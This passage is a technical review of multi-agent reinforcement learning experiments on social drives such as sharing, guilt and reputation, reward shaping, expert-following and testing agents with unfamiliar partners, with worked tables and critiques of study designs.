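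Agents trained in the usual way didn't discover this and ate almost only red mushrooms. They learned to eat green ones when the researchers started with one player and gradually added the rest. If agents given a sharing drive in this game switched from red to green and the drive-ablated baseline did not, the drive would only have helped them find what was already best for them. An experimenter might wrongly conclude that the drive had outweighed their self-interest.

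### What several environments can reveal about a reward

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to infer an agent's reward function from its behavior, but many reward functions fit the same behavior. Even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with anything the agent does, because it gives the agent no reason to prefer one action to another.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) separates two reasons why an agent's behavior can fit more than one reward function. Some reward functions differ only in scale or by a constant. Doubling every reward or adding 1 to the reward in every state leaves an ideal agent's behavior the same in every environment, so the difference doesn't matter. Other reward functions lead to different behavior, but not in the environment the observer chose. Observing the agent in more environments resolves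 this second ambiguity.

Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x. It may value only x, or it may also value another square, y, on the way. The observer can find out which by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is 4 steps away and x is 11, y must have some value. For an agent that discounts rewards by 20% per step, as in Amin and Singh's simulations, y must be worth at least 0.8⁷, or about a fifth, of what x is worth.

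Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can rearrange the environment at will needs only a few experiments, and the number grows with the logarithm of the number of states. The observer first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there and a gamble between the best and worst states. The observer adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent, and those odds show how much the state is worth to the agent. By contrast, in simulations with rewards between 0 and 10 on a 100-square grid, the best method that used a single maze had an error of more than 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses multiple tasks to resolve ambiguity about the agent's rewards, and aims to generalize to new tasks.

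With several agents, changing an agent's partners can serve the same purpose as moving the walls. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, assume that each agent's reward is its own payoff plus λ times the average payoff of the others, where λ may be negative for a spiteful agent. They prove that observing one group is generally not enough to recover the agents' own payoffs, even if the observer knows every λ. Under certain conditions, observing each agent in two different groups is enough to recover these payoffs up to a constant. Three agents who play in pairs form three groups, with each agent in two of them.

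An experimenter who wrote the reward function already knows the reward, but needs to find out whether the behavior depends on one term of it. The experimenter can delete that term and train the same agent again from scratch, which isn't possible with a mouse.

The two agents can still behave the same way in the wrong environment, as in the rows of the earlier worked example where both helped or neither did. The experimenter needs an environment where the two reward functions favor different actions, and can often work out which environments to try because both functions are known.

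Amin and Singh's theory also assumes that agents behave optimally. Trained agents can respond to differences that optimal agents would ignore. For example, Mohamed and colleagues found that rescaling selfish agents' rewards improved their harvest. A difference in behavior between trained agents may therefore come from learning, even when optimal agents would behave the same.

### Sweeping the drive and a payoff together

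Some recent studies systematically vary the weight of a social drive. Willis and colleagues had each of seven agents keep a proportion s of its reward and divide the rest equally among the other six, which has the same effect as a drive that values other players' apples. They trained the agents to be selfish, then lowered s in stages. These are the results for Harvest near the point where cooperation appeared.

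| Proportion kept (s) | Value of another player's apple relative to one's own | Mean collective reward | Standard deviation over five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.20 | 208 | 231 |
| 0.33 | 0.33 | 295 | 171 |
| 0.29 | 0.40 | 540 | 45 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 510 | 48 |
| 0.22 | 0.60 | 524 | 30 |

To learn to cooperate, the agents had to value another player's apple about 0.4 times as much as their own in Harvest, and about 0.5 times as much in Clean Up. These thresholds depend on where training starts. Agents that had learned to play alone, and had never become selfish in a group, also learned to cooperate with a slightly lower weight on others, though more slowly.

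The threshold for Harvest also applies only to groups of seven. Selfish agents managed the apples well in groups of two to four and exhausted them in groups of five or more, because each agent in a larger group bears less of the damage it does. The same drive would probably make little difference in a test with four players. Willis and colleagues suggest making resources scarcer in future work, but they didn't vary scarcity together with the sharing.

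Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, varied both players' empathy weights in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. An agent with weight λ values an outcome at (1 − λ) times its own payoff plus λ times its partner's. In a single round, cooperating with a cooperator is better than defecting when 3 > 5(1 − λ), or λ > 0.4. Cooperating with a defector is better when 5λ > 1, or λ > 0.2. An agent with a weight above 0.4 should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does, and a selfish partner can exploit it every time. Albarracin and colleagues found such exploitation when the weights were very unequal, and lasting cooperation when both were high enough. Learning to predict the partner did not make agents with a weight of zero cooperate.

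The sweep shows how the drive's effect depends on the partner, but all the games used the same payoffs. To find out how a drive interacts with the environment, an experimenter should vary both the drive's weight and at least one payoff in the same experiment.

The two-player dilemma shows what such a grid should look like. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets R = 1 and P = 0, and describes the other payoffs by the gain from exploiting a cooperator, D_g = T − R, and the loss from being exploited, D_r = P − S. If we add guilt with weight β, an agent should cooperate with a cooperator when β > D_g/(1 + D_g + D_r). The table gives the predictions for D_r = 0.5.

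| Partner and gain from exploiting it | β = 0 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates, D_g = −0.2 | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperates, D_g = 0.1 | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperates, D_g = 0.5 | Defect | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Cooperates, D_g = 1 | Defect | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Always defects, any D_g | Defect | Defect | Defect | Defect |

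In the top row, even selfish agents should cooperate. If they don't, they haven't learned the game, and their failure to cooperate in the other rows means little. In the middle rows, the guilt needed for cooperation rises with the temptation to defect. This pattern is better evidence for the drive than a difference in any single cell, because few rival explanations predict how much guilt is needed at each level of temptation.

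In the bottom row, neither the payoffs nor guilt gives the agent a reason to cooperate, so any cooperation must have another cause. The row also distinguishes guilt from a flat bonus for cooperating, because a bonus of more than 0.5 would make the agent cooperate even with a partner that always defects, whereas no amount of guilt would.

In a game like Harvest, we can't calculate the boundary exactly, but the same design applies. The payoff setting should change how much reward an agent gives up by helping, without changing how hard helping is to learn or how the experimenter measures it. A fixed reward penalty for each helpful act does this better than a lower apple supply, which also gives agents fewer rewards to learn from. In some settings, helping should reduce the agent's total reward over any time scale, as in Dictate apples, where the other agent can never return the help. Because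 the outcome can depend on the initial policy, the experimenter should also train agents from both selfish and cooperative starting policies.

The results should include every cell of the grid. As with the tuned influence agents, a setting chosen as the best needs new runs. Mohamed and colleagues fixed all their settings before the runs they reported. Showing each run separately also helps. In Willis and colleagues' Harvest experiments, the standard deviation at s = 0.46 was larger than the mean, which suggests that some groups kept their apples growing while others lost nearly all of them, so the average of 208 may not describe any of the five groups well.

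## Reputation-seeking agents that cannot tell who is who

In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025), Edward Hughes, Tina Zhu and colleagues designed a drive to represent the human wish for a good reputation. It is based on comparing how much the agents have cleaned the river, whereas guilt and envy are based on comparing how many apples they have eaten. The researchers trained agents with this drive in Clean Up, hid information about who had been cleaning, and ran a similar test on people.

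### A penalty for cleaning less than the group

Each agent's reward is its environment payoff plus

r_i = −α · max(c̄ − c_self, 0) − β · max(c_self − c̄, 0)

Here c_self is a running record of the agent's own cleaning, and c̄ is the group's average record. At every step, the program multiplies each agent's record by 0.97 and adds 1 if that agent is cleaning. Each agent has its own randomly chosen weights, with α between 2.4 and 3.0 and β between 0.16 and 0.20.

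Suppose one agent has a record of 5 and the other four have 0, so the average is 1. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, the cleaner loses 0.72 for being 4 above the average. Each of the others loses 2.7 for being 1 below it, and can reduce that loss by cleaning.

The drive rewards agents for keeping up with one another rather than for cleaning itself, since the penalty is zero whenever all five records are equal, even if nobody cleans. The penalty for falling behind is 15 times the penalty for being ahead by the same amount, so if one agent cleans a little by accident, the others should start cleaning too. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues base the drive on competitive altruism, the theory that people compete to appear more generous than their peers.

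### The same test on people and agents

The human experiment had 120 participants in groups of five. Each group played seven episodes of about two minutes in each of two conditions, and half the groups started with each condition. Participants earned half a penny per point. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different color, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, all the other players were lavender, and participants saw only their own bar.

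For each condition, the researchers also trained 120 agents and drew five at random for every episode. Agents in the identifiable condition received the group's cleaning records as input. In the anonymous condition, the program corrupted the records. The researchers then stopped learning and tested 24 groups per condition for seven episodes each.

| Average per group and episode | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
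|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Points earned by the group | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. People and agents played with different episode lengths and growth rates, so each should be compared across conditions rather than with the other. Among both people and agents, groups cleaned more, earned more and took turns more when players were identifiable, and all the differences were statistically significant.

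The paper's claim that anonymity "destroys" cooperation is too strong. Anonymous people still cleaned 85% as much as identifiable people and earned 80% as many points. In episodes where all five people cleaned very little, they collected about 110 apples each, or 550 as a group, far below the average anonymous group's 982 points.

The 24 groups of agents also provide less evidence than 24 independent training runs would, because all 120 agents in a condition learned together as one population. Training several populations per condition would show how much the averages vary by chance.

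The reward formula may explain much of the agents' turn-taking. After an agent stops cleaning, its record halves about every 23 steps. An agent that has just cleaned is usually ahead of the average and loses a little more by continuing, while agents in the orchard fall behind and can reduce their penalty by taking over. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues suggest instead that turn-taking is easy to discover, because apples reliably become scarcer soon after a cleaner leaves the river. They think agents are much less likely to discover the alternative, in which each agent cleans its own stretch of river. Changing the decay factor from 0.97 to 0.99, which makes a record take about 69 steps to halve, would help compare the explanations. If the formula determines the timing of turns, they should become longer.

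### Two readings of one data set

The data first appeared in McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), *Deep reinforcement learning models the emergent dynamics of human cooperation*. The 2025 paper reports the same experiments and numbers with a different interpretation.

McKee and colleagues present the agents' behavior as predictions that the human data confirm. They assume that people's concern for reputation is an intrinsic reward, and conclude that this motivation leads groups to take turns. The 2025 paper doesn't make that assumption. It treats the human results as facts that any good model should reproduce, and allows that people may cooperate for reasons other than reputation. This reading is more cautious and fits the evidence better, because neither experiment removed the wish for a good reputation while keeping everything else the same.

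The two papers also describe the agents' anonymous condition differently. According to McKee and colleagues, an agent received no updates about others more than 9 cells away in a 23-by-16-cell world. According to the 2025 paper, substantial noise corrupted the records. With the range limit, an agent in the orchard should get little or no penalty, because it compares itself mostly with others who are eating. Near the river, the drive should work as usual. With noise, every agent should get a penalty that depends partly on chance. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which method the program used.

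### What the mask takes away

Observation masking is hard to interpret in this experiment because the agent uses the cleaning records both as an input to its policy and to compute its penalty. Corrupting them therefore both disrupts the drive and deprives the agent of information. Masked agents may clean less because the penalty no longer tracks their cleaning, or because they can't tell when it is their turn.

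In the food-sharing worlds, Yoshida and Man's cognitive condition separated the effect of information from the effect of motivation. An experimenter could do the same for the reputation drive by giving the policy and the penalty separate copies of the records and masking each copy independently.

| Records the policy receives | Records the penalty uses | Group's points |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 604 |
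| Masked | Masked | 339 |
| Accurate | Masked | Not tested |
| Masked | Accurate | Not tested |

If agents with accurate inputs and a masked penalty scored close to 604, information would explain most of the difference. If agents with masked inputs and an accurate penalty scored close to 604, the drive would explain most of it. The agents with masked inputs might also clean a lot but at the wrong times, just as the affective agents overfed a Partner whose hunger they couldn't see.

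The supplement also reports no ablation in which agents were trained with α and β at zero, and no tests of groups in a condition other than the one they trained in. The researchers ran two of the eight combinations below.

| Drive in training | Records in training | Points when tested with accurate records | Points when tested with masked records |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | Accurate | 604 | Not tested |
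| On | Masked | Not tested | 339 |
| Off | Accurate | Not tested | Not tested |
| Off | Masked | Not tested | Not tested |

The bottom rows are missing, so we don't know what agents would score without the drive. We can't use the anonymous agents' 339 points as that score, because the masked drive may still have had some effect. Plain A3C agents in the influence experiments scored 89 in Clean Up. The settings differ (in particular, the reputation agents' test episodes began with a clean river and a full orchard), but the gap is large enough to suggest that the mask weakened the drive without switching it off.

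The row with accurate records and no drive is the matched baseline. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives some reason to expect a low score there. In its simulations, agents used a co-player's reputation to decide whether helping was worth the reward they would give up. Reputation alone was not enough to produce cooperation, but reputation combined with intrinsic rewards could produce it. Those agents did not play Clean Up, so their failure to cooperate can't substitute for the missing baseline score.

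The missing tests in the top two rows would show when the mask has its effect. Learning has stopped by the time of testing, so the drive can no longer change any policy and only the inputs matter. If agents trained with accurate records clean just as much when the experimenter masks the records at test, they have learned a habit of cleaning that doesn't depend on monitoring the others. If they clean less, they may be using the records, but noise that they never met in training could also confuse them. Replacing the records with real ones from another episode is a better test, because the input looks normal but contains no information about the current group.

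### Masking identity alone

The agents' drive doesn't depend on who is who, even though the experiment is about anonymity. The penalty uses only an agent's own record and the group average, so swapping the other four agents' names wouldn't change it.

This weakens one of the paper's arguments. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues expect anonymity to reduce cooperation in their model but not in the earlier ones, because drives such as inequity aversion depend on how rewards are distributed and not on who receives them. Their own drive has the same property. The mask works because it corrupts the amounts, and corrupting the amounts that others have eaten would probably disrupt guilt and envy too. To remove identity alone, an experimenter could shuffle the other agents' records among them at every step without changing the values. The penalty would not change, so any change in behavior would come from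 the policy's inputs.

The human experiment also changed several things at once. Participants in the anonymous condition lost both the colors that identify players and the bars, which also show how much the group is cleaning. With colors and bars, people can decide whose turn it is to clean and fine a particular free rider. Participants reported more concern about what others thought of their cleaning in the identifiable condition, averaging 4.0 on a seven-point scale against 1.8 in the anonymous condition. This fits the reputation account but doesn't show that the concern caused the extra cleaning. A third condition could show everyone's bars without linking them to players, so that people would know how much the group was cleaning but nobody could earn a personal reputation.

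### A small penalty can be a strong incentive

Hughes, Zhu and colleagues report that once learning has settled, the intrinsic reward is always small compared with the reward from apples. It is also never positive, so agents can get a positive reward only by eating. They conclude that the drive nudges learning so that the population explores different policies and discovers cleaning, rather than acting as a pure taste for altruism.

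The formula doesn't reward cleaning itself, so the agents clearly aren't cleaning for its own sake. But a small penalty after training doesn't show that the drive only helped them learn. Drivers who obey the speed limit pay no fines, yet many of them might speed if the fines were abolished. Whether the drive still matters after training depends on how much an agent would lose by cleaning less.

Under the published formula, a group that cleans for 422 steps in a 1,000-step episode has an average record of about 2.8. An agent that never cleaned would be roughly that far behind and lose about 7.6 per step, while the average agent earns 0.12 per step from apples. By this estimate, the penalty gives agents a very strong reason to keep cleaning, even if they rarely incur it.

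The same arithmetic makes it hard to see how the total penalty could be small. If one agent cleans for 30 steps in a row while the others eat, its record reaches 20 and the average reaches 4, so each of the others loses about 11 on the next step alone. Agents that take turns should often be in this position. The program may scale the records down in a way the paper doesn't describe, but even if constant cleaning gave an agent a record of only 1, an agent that never cleaned would still lose about 0.23 per step, nearly twice what it earns from apples. The paper's statistical test doesn't resolve this, because it shows only that agents received significantly less intrinsic reward than apple reward, which would be true of a negative reward of any size.

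### Rewards that change only the learning

Some added rewards provably leave the best policy alone. The standard example is potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell analyzed in 1999. The designer assigns each state s of the world a number Φ(s), its potential. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is 3 in the river and 0 in the orchard, and γ = 0.99. An agent that steps into the river receives 0.99 × 3 = 2.97. If it steps out again on its next move, it receives −3, which counts for 0.99 × −3 = −2.97 after discounting. The two rewards cancel. If the agent stays in the river, it loses 0.03 at each step, and these losses plus the final exit again cancel the 2.97 exactly.

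If the potential at the end of an episode counts as zero, all the potentials cancel except the first, and the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy gets the same total, so the shaping can't make one policy better than another. It can still have a large effect on learning. An untrained agent that wanders into the river gets an immediate reward, spends more time there, and is more likely to find out that cleaning makes apples grow.

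The same reasoning applies to a group. No agent's total shaping reward depends on what anyone does, so shaping doesn't change the equilibria, the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. But if the game has several equilibria, shaping can influence which one the agents reach. A drive of this kind would lead the population to a different outcome without giving any agent a lasting reason to clean, as Hughes, Zhu and colleagues describe.

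Intrinsic motivations are equivalent to shaping only in the broad sense that both add a term to the reward, though their paper calls the two mathematically equivalent. The reputation penalty is not potential-based. An agent that stays behind the group loses reward at every step and doesn't get it back by catching up, so the penalty can change which policy is best.

An experimenter could build a potential-based version by using the penalty formula as the potential. An agent would then lose reward as it fell behind and recover it by catching up. Comparing this version with the original penalty would test whether the penalty acts as a training aid, as the correcting term in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* does, but without estimates of long-run value, because the designer knows the potential. Both methods are limited because their proofs concern the best policy, which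 a real learner may not have found when training stops.

### Taking the drive away

To test the reputation drive by withdrawing it, an experimenter would make two sets of copies of the trained agents from the identifiable condition and set α and β to zero in one set, which removes the penalty. Both sets would keep the cleaning records as inputs and continue learning for the same number of steps. If the agents without the penalty then cleaned less than the others, the penalty had been sustaining at least part of the cleaning.

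Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, ran a test of this kind with a reward for helping. An agent moved around a small grid where a boulder blocked another player's path to its goal. A simulated caregiver rewarded the agent whenever the other player reached the goal, and the agent learned to help by moving the boulder. After 2,400 episodes the caregiver left and the reward stopped. The agent kept learning, and it soon stopped helping.

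The reward came from a caregiver, not a built-in drive, but a learning algorithm treats the two alike. The caregiver was the only source of reward for helping, so the result shows that a withdrawal test can detect the loss of behavior that the environment's payoffs don't support. Someone testing the reputation drive could include a similar task to check that training continues for long enough after the drive is removed. If agents didn't give up unrewarded helping in that time, continued cleaning in Clean Up would be weak evidence that the environment's payoffs support it.

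Other learners kept helping after the caregiver left. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner had given each one a second network, which learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the learner's situation and action. Once the caregiver was gone, the learner used these predictions as its reward.

An agent that has learned a substitute for a reward can therefore keep up a behavior after the reward is removed, even when the environment gives no reason for it. The reputation agents have no network that could learn such a substitute, so the test is easier to interpret for them than for people. A person who keeps cleaning after the bars disappear may have found that cleaning benefits them, or may have come to value a clean river.

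The predicted reward that replaces the caregiver's can also mislead the learner. In a simpler task, where the caregiver rewarded the learner for reaching a green square, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained the predicting network on only a twelfth of the data. After the caregiver left, the agent learned to move in loops and reached the square less often, even as its predicted reward rose. A withdrawal test should therefore measure the behavior itself, not the reward the agent receives.

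Nobody has reported a withdrawal test of the reputation drive, but the human data suggest what behavior the payoffs in Clean Up might sustain. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues classified a person as a cooperator in an episode if that person cleaned for at least 76 steps, and as a defector otherwise.

| Number of the other four who cooperate | Apples for a cooperator | Apples for a defector |
|---|---|---|
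| None | 150 | 110 |
| All four | 372 | 466 |

People collected more apples by cleaning when all their companions defected, and more by free riding when all their companions cooperated. If agents face the same pattern of payoffs, removing the drive should reduce cleaning without ending it.

The training method in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* provides some evidence for this. Willis and colleagues first taught a single agent to clean, in a version of Clean Up where pollution stayed low enough for cleaning to produce apples. Every player in the later groups started with this agent's policy, so none had to discover cleaning. As the researchers added selfish players, they also increased apple growth. The group's harvest rose steadily and did not collapse as it did in the game Harvest. But to do as well as agents that shared all their rewards equally, the seven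 players had to value one another's apples about half as much as their own. The payoffs therefore seem to sustain some cleaning once agents know how to do it, while the best results need a lasting incentive.

Willis and colleagues also changed the rewards in stages, because a sudden change can make a network forget what it has learned. A withdrawal test should do the same. Otherwise, agents might stop cleaning because the change disrupted their learning, even if cleaning still increased their reward.

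## Agents tested with absent, frozen and unfamiliar partners

A withdrawal test removes the drive and leaves the partners unchanged. An experimenter can also keep the agent's reward the same and change the partners, to find out whether a behavior depends on something the partners supply, such as repayment or information. Researchers at DeepMind made an agent's partner disappear partway through an episode in one study, and replaced partners with strangers in another project.

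### Following an expert without a reward for it

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained agents to learn from a partner's behavior and to keep using what they had learned after the partner left. The agent moves around a three-dimensional world with several colored spheres. It earns 1 point for entering a sphere in the correct order and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The correct order is a cycle that the program draws at random for each episode and hides from the agent. Both directions around the cycle count as correct. With five spheres there are 24 possible cycles, two of them correct, so a random guess is right one time in 12.

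The partner, or expert, is a scripted bot that knows the order. The agent gets no reward for imitating the expert or staying near it. The expert supplies only information and never reciprocates anything the agent does. A preprint of the study, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), proves that the expert's behavior would make no difference to what an agent learned if the agent could observe everything that affects its reward and learned a separate value for every state of the world.

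The agents do have one built-in social bias, although it isn't a reward. During training, the network also has to predict where the expert is, much like the auxiliary task in the influence experiments. Agents trained without this task scored zero, so the environment payoff alone was not enough here. Those agents had a motive to follow the expert but didn't attend to it. Bhoopchand and colleagues think a simpler world or a better learning algorithm might make the extra task unnecessary.

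### Scoring an agent with and without the expert

Expert dropout means hiding the expert from the agent for part of an episode. During training, the expert appears and disappears at random moments. To measure what the agent learns from it, the researchers compare three episodes, with the expert present throughout, present for the first half only, and absent throughout. If the agent's scores are A_full, A_half and A_solo, and the expert's own score is E, the cultural transmission score is

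CT = ½ · (A_full − A_solo)/E + ½ · (A_half − A_solo)/E

The table shows what different agents would get if the expert scored 20.

| Agent | Expert present | Present for half | Absent | CT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows, but remembers nothing | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Follows, then remembers the order | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1 |
| Follows and remembers imperfectly | 15 | 15 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Finds the order alone | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
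| Never scores | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CT is hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it. A CT of 0 can mean that the agent is independent or that it has learned nothing, and a CT of 0.75 can mean perfect following or a mixture of fair following and fair memory.

The researchers tested their best agent in worlds it had not trained in. In flat worlds with four spheres and no obstacles, it reached a CT of 0.85.

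An agent might get a high CT without using the expert's information, because the mere presence of a companion might change how it behaves. To test for this, Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a method from research on animal imitation. They had the expert demonstrate one direction around the cycle in some episodes and the other direction in the rest. Both directions earned the same reward, so an agent that responded only to company would have matched the expert's direction about half the time. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle that the agent completed went the way the expert had gone. However, the trials appear to come from one selected agent, so they don't show how reliably training produces agents that copy.

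### A partner that matters only during learning

Agents trained in a small, flat world first learned to follow the expert, and CT rose to 0.75. They then learned to remember the order of the spheres, and CT approached 1. Later, CT fell towards 0 while the score kept rising, because the agents had learned to discover the order by trying out spheres. They also became more efficient than the expert, which always passed through the center of each sphere although touching the edge was enough.

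Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment in this way. They learned to avoid the spheres and scored zero. Agents therefore needed an expert to learn the task, but not to solve it once trained. An experimenter who removed the expert only after training might wrongly conclude that the agent had never needed it.

The decline in following is also evidence that the environment payoff had been sustaining it. An agent with a strong enough reward for company would have stayed near the expert even after it no longer needed the expert's help. The study's supplement, *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, describes a similar result from an earlier experiment by Borsa and colleagues. Agents in that experiment learned to follow an expert through a maze, then learned to solve the maze alone when the researchers removed the expert over the course of training.

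Whether an agent keeps following an expert depends on how hard the task is. Bhoopchand and colleagues trained their best agent with a program that made the worlds harder when CT rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75. This agent never became independent of the expert, so someone who saw only the final result could mistake its following for a fixed disposition.

### Following a partner at a loss

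Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, paired the same kind of agent with an "anti-expert" that visits the spheres in a wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert and lost more and more reward, although it could observe the losses. Standing still or moving at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The preprint reports that the agent also kept following an expert that switched to a wrong order halfway through, and that it repeated a wrong route after the expert had left.

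Nobody had given the agent a drive for company, though an observer might see it give up reward to stay with its partner and take that as strong evidence of one. All the experts in training had been nearly perfect, so following the partner had always earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order, and training could not favor either policy. The researchers had also stopped the agent's learning before the test, so its losses could not change its policy.

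Giving up reward is therefore good evidence of a drive only if the agent has had a chance to learn from the loss. In Dictate apples, agents with the guilt penalty gave up apples throughout training and still pressed the button, but this agent met the anti-expert only after training.

### Melting Pot and its strangers

In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) tested groups of agents with partners they had never met. The agents under test, called the focal population, learn together in a game such as Clean Up. They then play it with a background population of bots that the researchers trained separately. Neither population learns during the test.

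Resident mode puts the focal agents in the majority and tests whether their cooperation survives a few strangers. Visitor mode puts the bots in the majority and tests whether a newcomer can fit in with their conventions. In the universalization test, every player is a copy of the same focal agent, which exposes groups that depend on a division of labor. For example, two of the five guilty agents in Clean Up did most of the cleaning, so five copies of one of the others might get very few apples.

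Researchers can design a bot to create a particular payoff. One of the bots in the game Clean Up cleans only when other players are cleaning, so an agent that starts cleaning can expect help. If the agent cleans with this bot but not with one that never cleans, its behavior depends on what its partner does in return.

The main score is the focal agents' average reward, excluding the bots'. For each scenario, Leibo and colleagues rescaled it so that the worst agent they tested got 0 and the best got 1. The worst was often an agent that acted at random, and the best was often an "exploiter" that had trained directly with the bots. The 2021 version had about 85 scenarios in 21 games, and *Melting Pot 2.0* has more than 250 in over 50 games.

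For three learning algorithms, the researchers trained ordinary selfish agents and prosocial agents, which received the average reward of the whole group. This is a built-in drive that values another player's apple as much as one's own, so comparing the two kinds of agent amounts to an ablation. The results varied by game:

- In Stag Hunt and a coordination game called Bach or Stravinsky, prosocial agents trained with two of the algorithms did about as well as selfish agents when they played with their training partners. With strangers, they scored closer to random, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors exploited them.
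- In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.
- Over all the games, prosocial agents scored lower than selfish ones.

These scores measure how well an agent does for itself, so an agent that keeps helping defectors scores poorly. The bots' reward is better evidence about a social drive. On average, the bots earned more with prosocial agents, which suggests the drive produced behavior that benefits strangers as well as training partners. The main exceptions were games the prosocial agents had not learned to play.

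Each kind of agent had only one training run in each game, so chance may explain some of the differences. Averaging rewards also shrinks the reward for an agent's own apple, to a seventh in a game with seven players. Since Mohamed and colleagues found that rescaling alone could increase a selfish group's harvest, selfish agents with rescaled rewards would be a useful additional baseline.

*Beyond the high score* (2025) analyzes the entries to a Melting Pot contest. It rates each scenario's demands on cooperation, then uses an entry's scores to estimate a profile of its abilities. An agent that fails with defectors could have the same average score as one that fails with strangers of any kind. The profile could distinguish them if the ratings separate the two kinds of failure.

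*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) describes a 2024 contest that applied a similar idea to agents based on language models. The agents entered situations that their developers didn't know in advance, and had to learn through interaction what counted as cooperation. It is harder to be sure that these situations were unfamiliar to the agents, because a language model's training data may include similar ones.

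Some Melting Pot results don't involve unfamiliar partners. *CoDreamer* (2024) uses four of the games but trains and tests agents in the original versions, without the background bots, and gives all agents a common reward. Its scores measure how well agents coordinate with the partners they trained with.

### What each substitute takes away

Different substitutes remove different payoffs, and most of them leave some reason for a selfish agent to behave socially.

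| Substitute | What it removes | What it can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen partner | The partner's learning | Repayment by a fixed rule |
| Fresh partner each episode | Private conventions and reputations | Repayment within an episode, and conventions that the whole pool shares |
| Script that never repays | Reciprocity | Useful information, and any reward for keeping the partner alive |
| Recording | Any response to the agent | Natural movement and the information in it |
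| Empty place | Everything the partner supplied | The rest of the environment |

When two agents learn together, each can change what the other learns. If an agent helps only those who help it, its partner may gradually learn to help in return. Freezing the partner's policy stops this learning, but a partner that had already learned to reciprocate will continue to do so. The Clean Up bot that cleans when others clean, for example, reciprocates without learning.

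Two agents that always play together can develop a private signal or become used to exchanging favors. Drawing a new partner from a pool for each episode prevents this, provided the agents can't recognize one another from earlier episodes. The reputation-seeking agents in Clean Up were matched this way, but the whole pool had learned together and could still share conventions. Melting Pot removes shared conventions too by testing agents with bots from outside the group.

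A scripted partner that never repays help sets p, the probability of repayment in the earlier worked example, to zero. The agent may still have other selfish reasons to help. For example, its own reward might stop if the partner starves. In the sphere world, the expert never repaid its followers either, but they gained by learning the order from it.

A recorded partner moves naturally, but the agent can't affect its movement. Bhoopchand and colleagues recorded a team member visiting the spheres and replayed the recording as the expert. They switched off collisions so that the agent couldn't block the expert. The agent followed the recording and remembered the route, so it didn't need a responsive partner in order to follow.

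Influence agents should behave differently with a recorded partner. Nothing they do can change what it does next, so their influence reward should fall to zero once their predictions are accurate. The experimenter would need many recordings, because an agent could memorize a single recording and stop watching it.

A partner that acts at random keeps moving but supplies little useful information. In the preprint, the researchers replaced a growing share of the expert's movement with noise. The agent found and remembered the correct route until the noise exceeded 30%, and it could still succeed by following the expert at 50% noise. Increasing the noise gradually shows how much useful information the behavior requires, which comparing a perfect expert with a random one would not show.

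The effect of removing a partner depends on the game. In the sphere world, each player earns its own reward, so removing the expert mainly removes information. In Harvest, removing a player also leaves more apples for the rest, and even selfish agents manage the apples well in small groups. If an agent became more restrained after a partner disappeared, the smaller group might be the cause. Replacing the partner with a scripted player that eats at the same rate and ignores everyone else would keep the demand for apples constant.

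### Changing the partner during training or at test

Using a substitute partner throughout training tests whether the agent needed the missing payoff to learn the behavior. Training the agent with its normal partner and introducing the substitute at test, after learning has stopped, shows what the learned behavior responds to.

Suppose helping reduces an agent's reward by 1.5. Its normal partner repays half the time, and each repayment is worth 5 to the agent. The partner gains 4 from being helped, and the agent's sympathy drive, if it has one, has a weight of 0.5. The substitute partner is a script that never repays.

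| Agent | Net gain from helping the normal partner | Net gain from helping the script | Trained with the script | Trained with the normal partner, tested with the script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive off | +1 | −1.5 | Should not help | May help from habit |
| Drive on | +3 | +0.5 | Should help | Should help |

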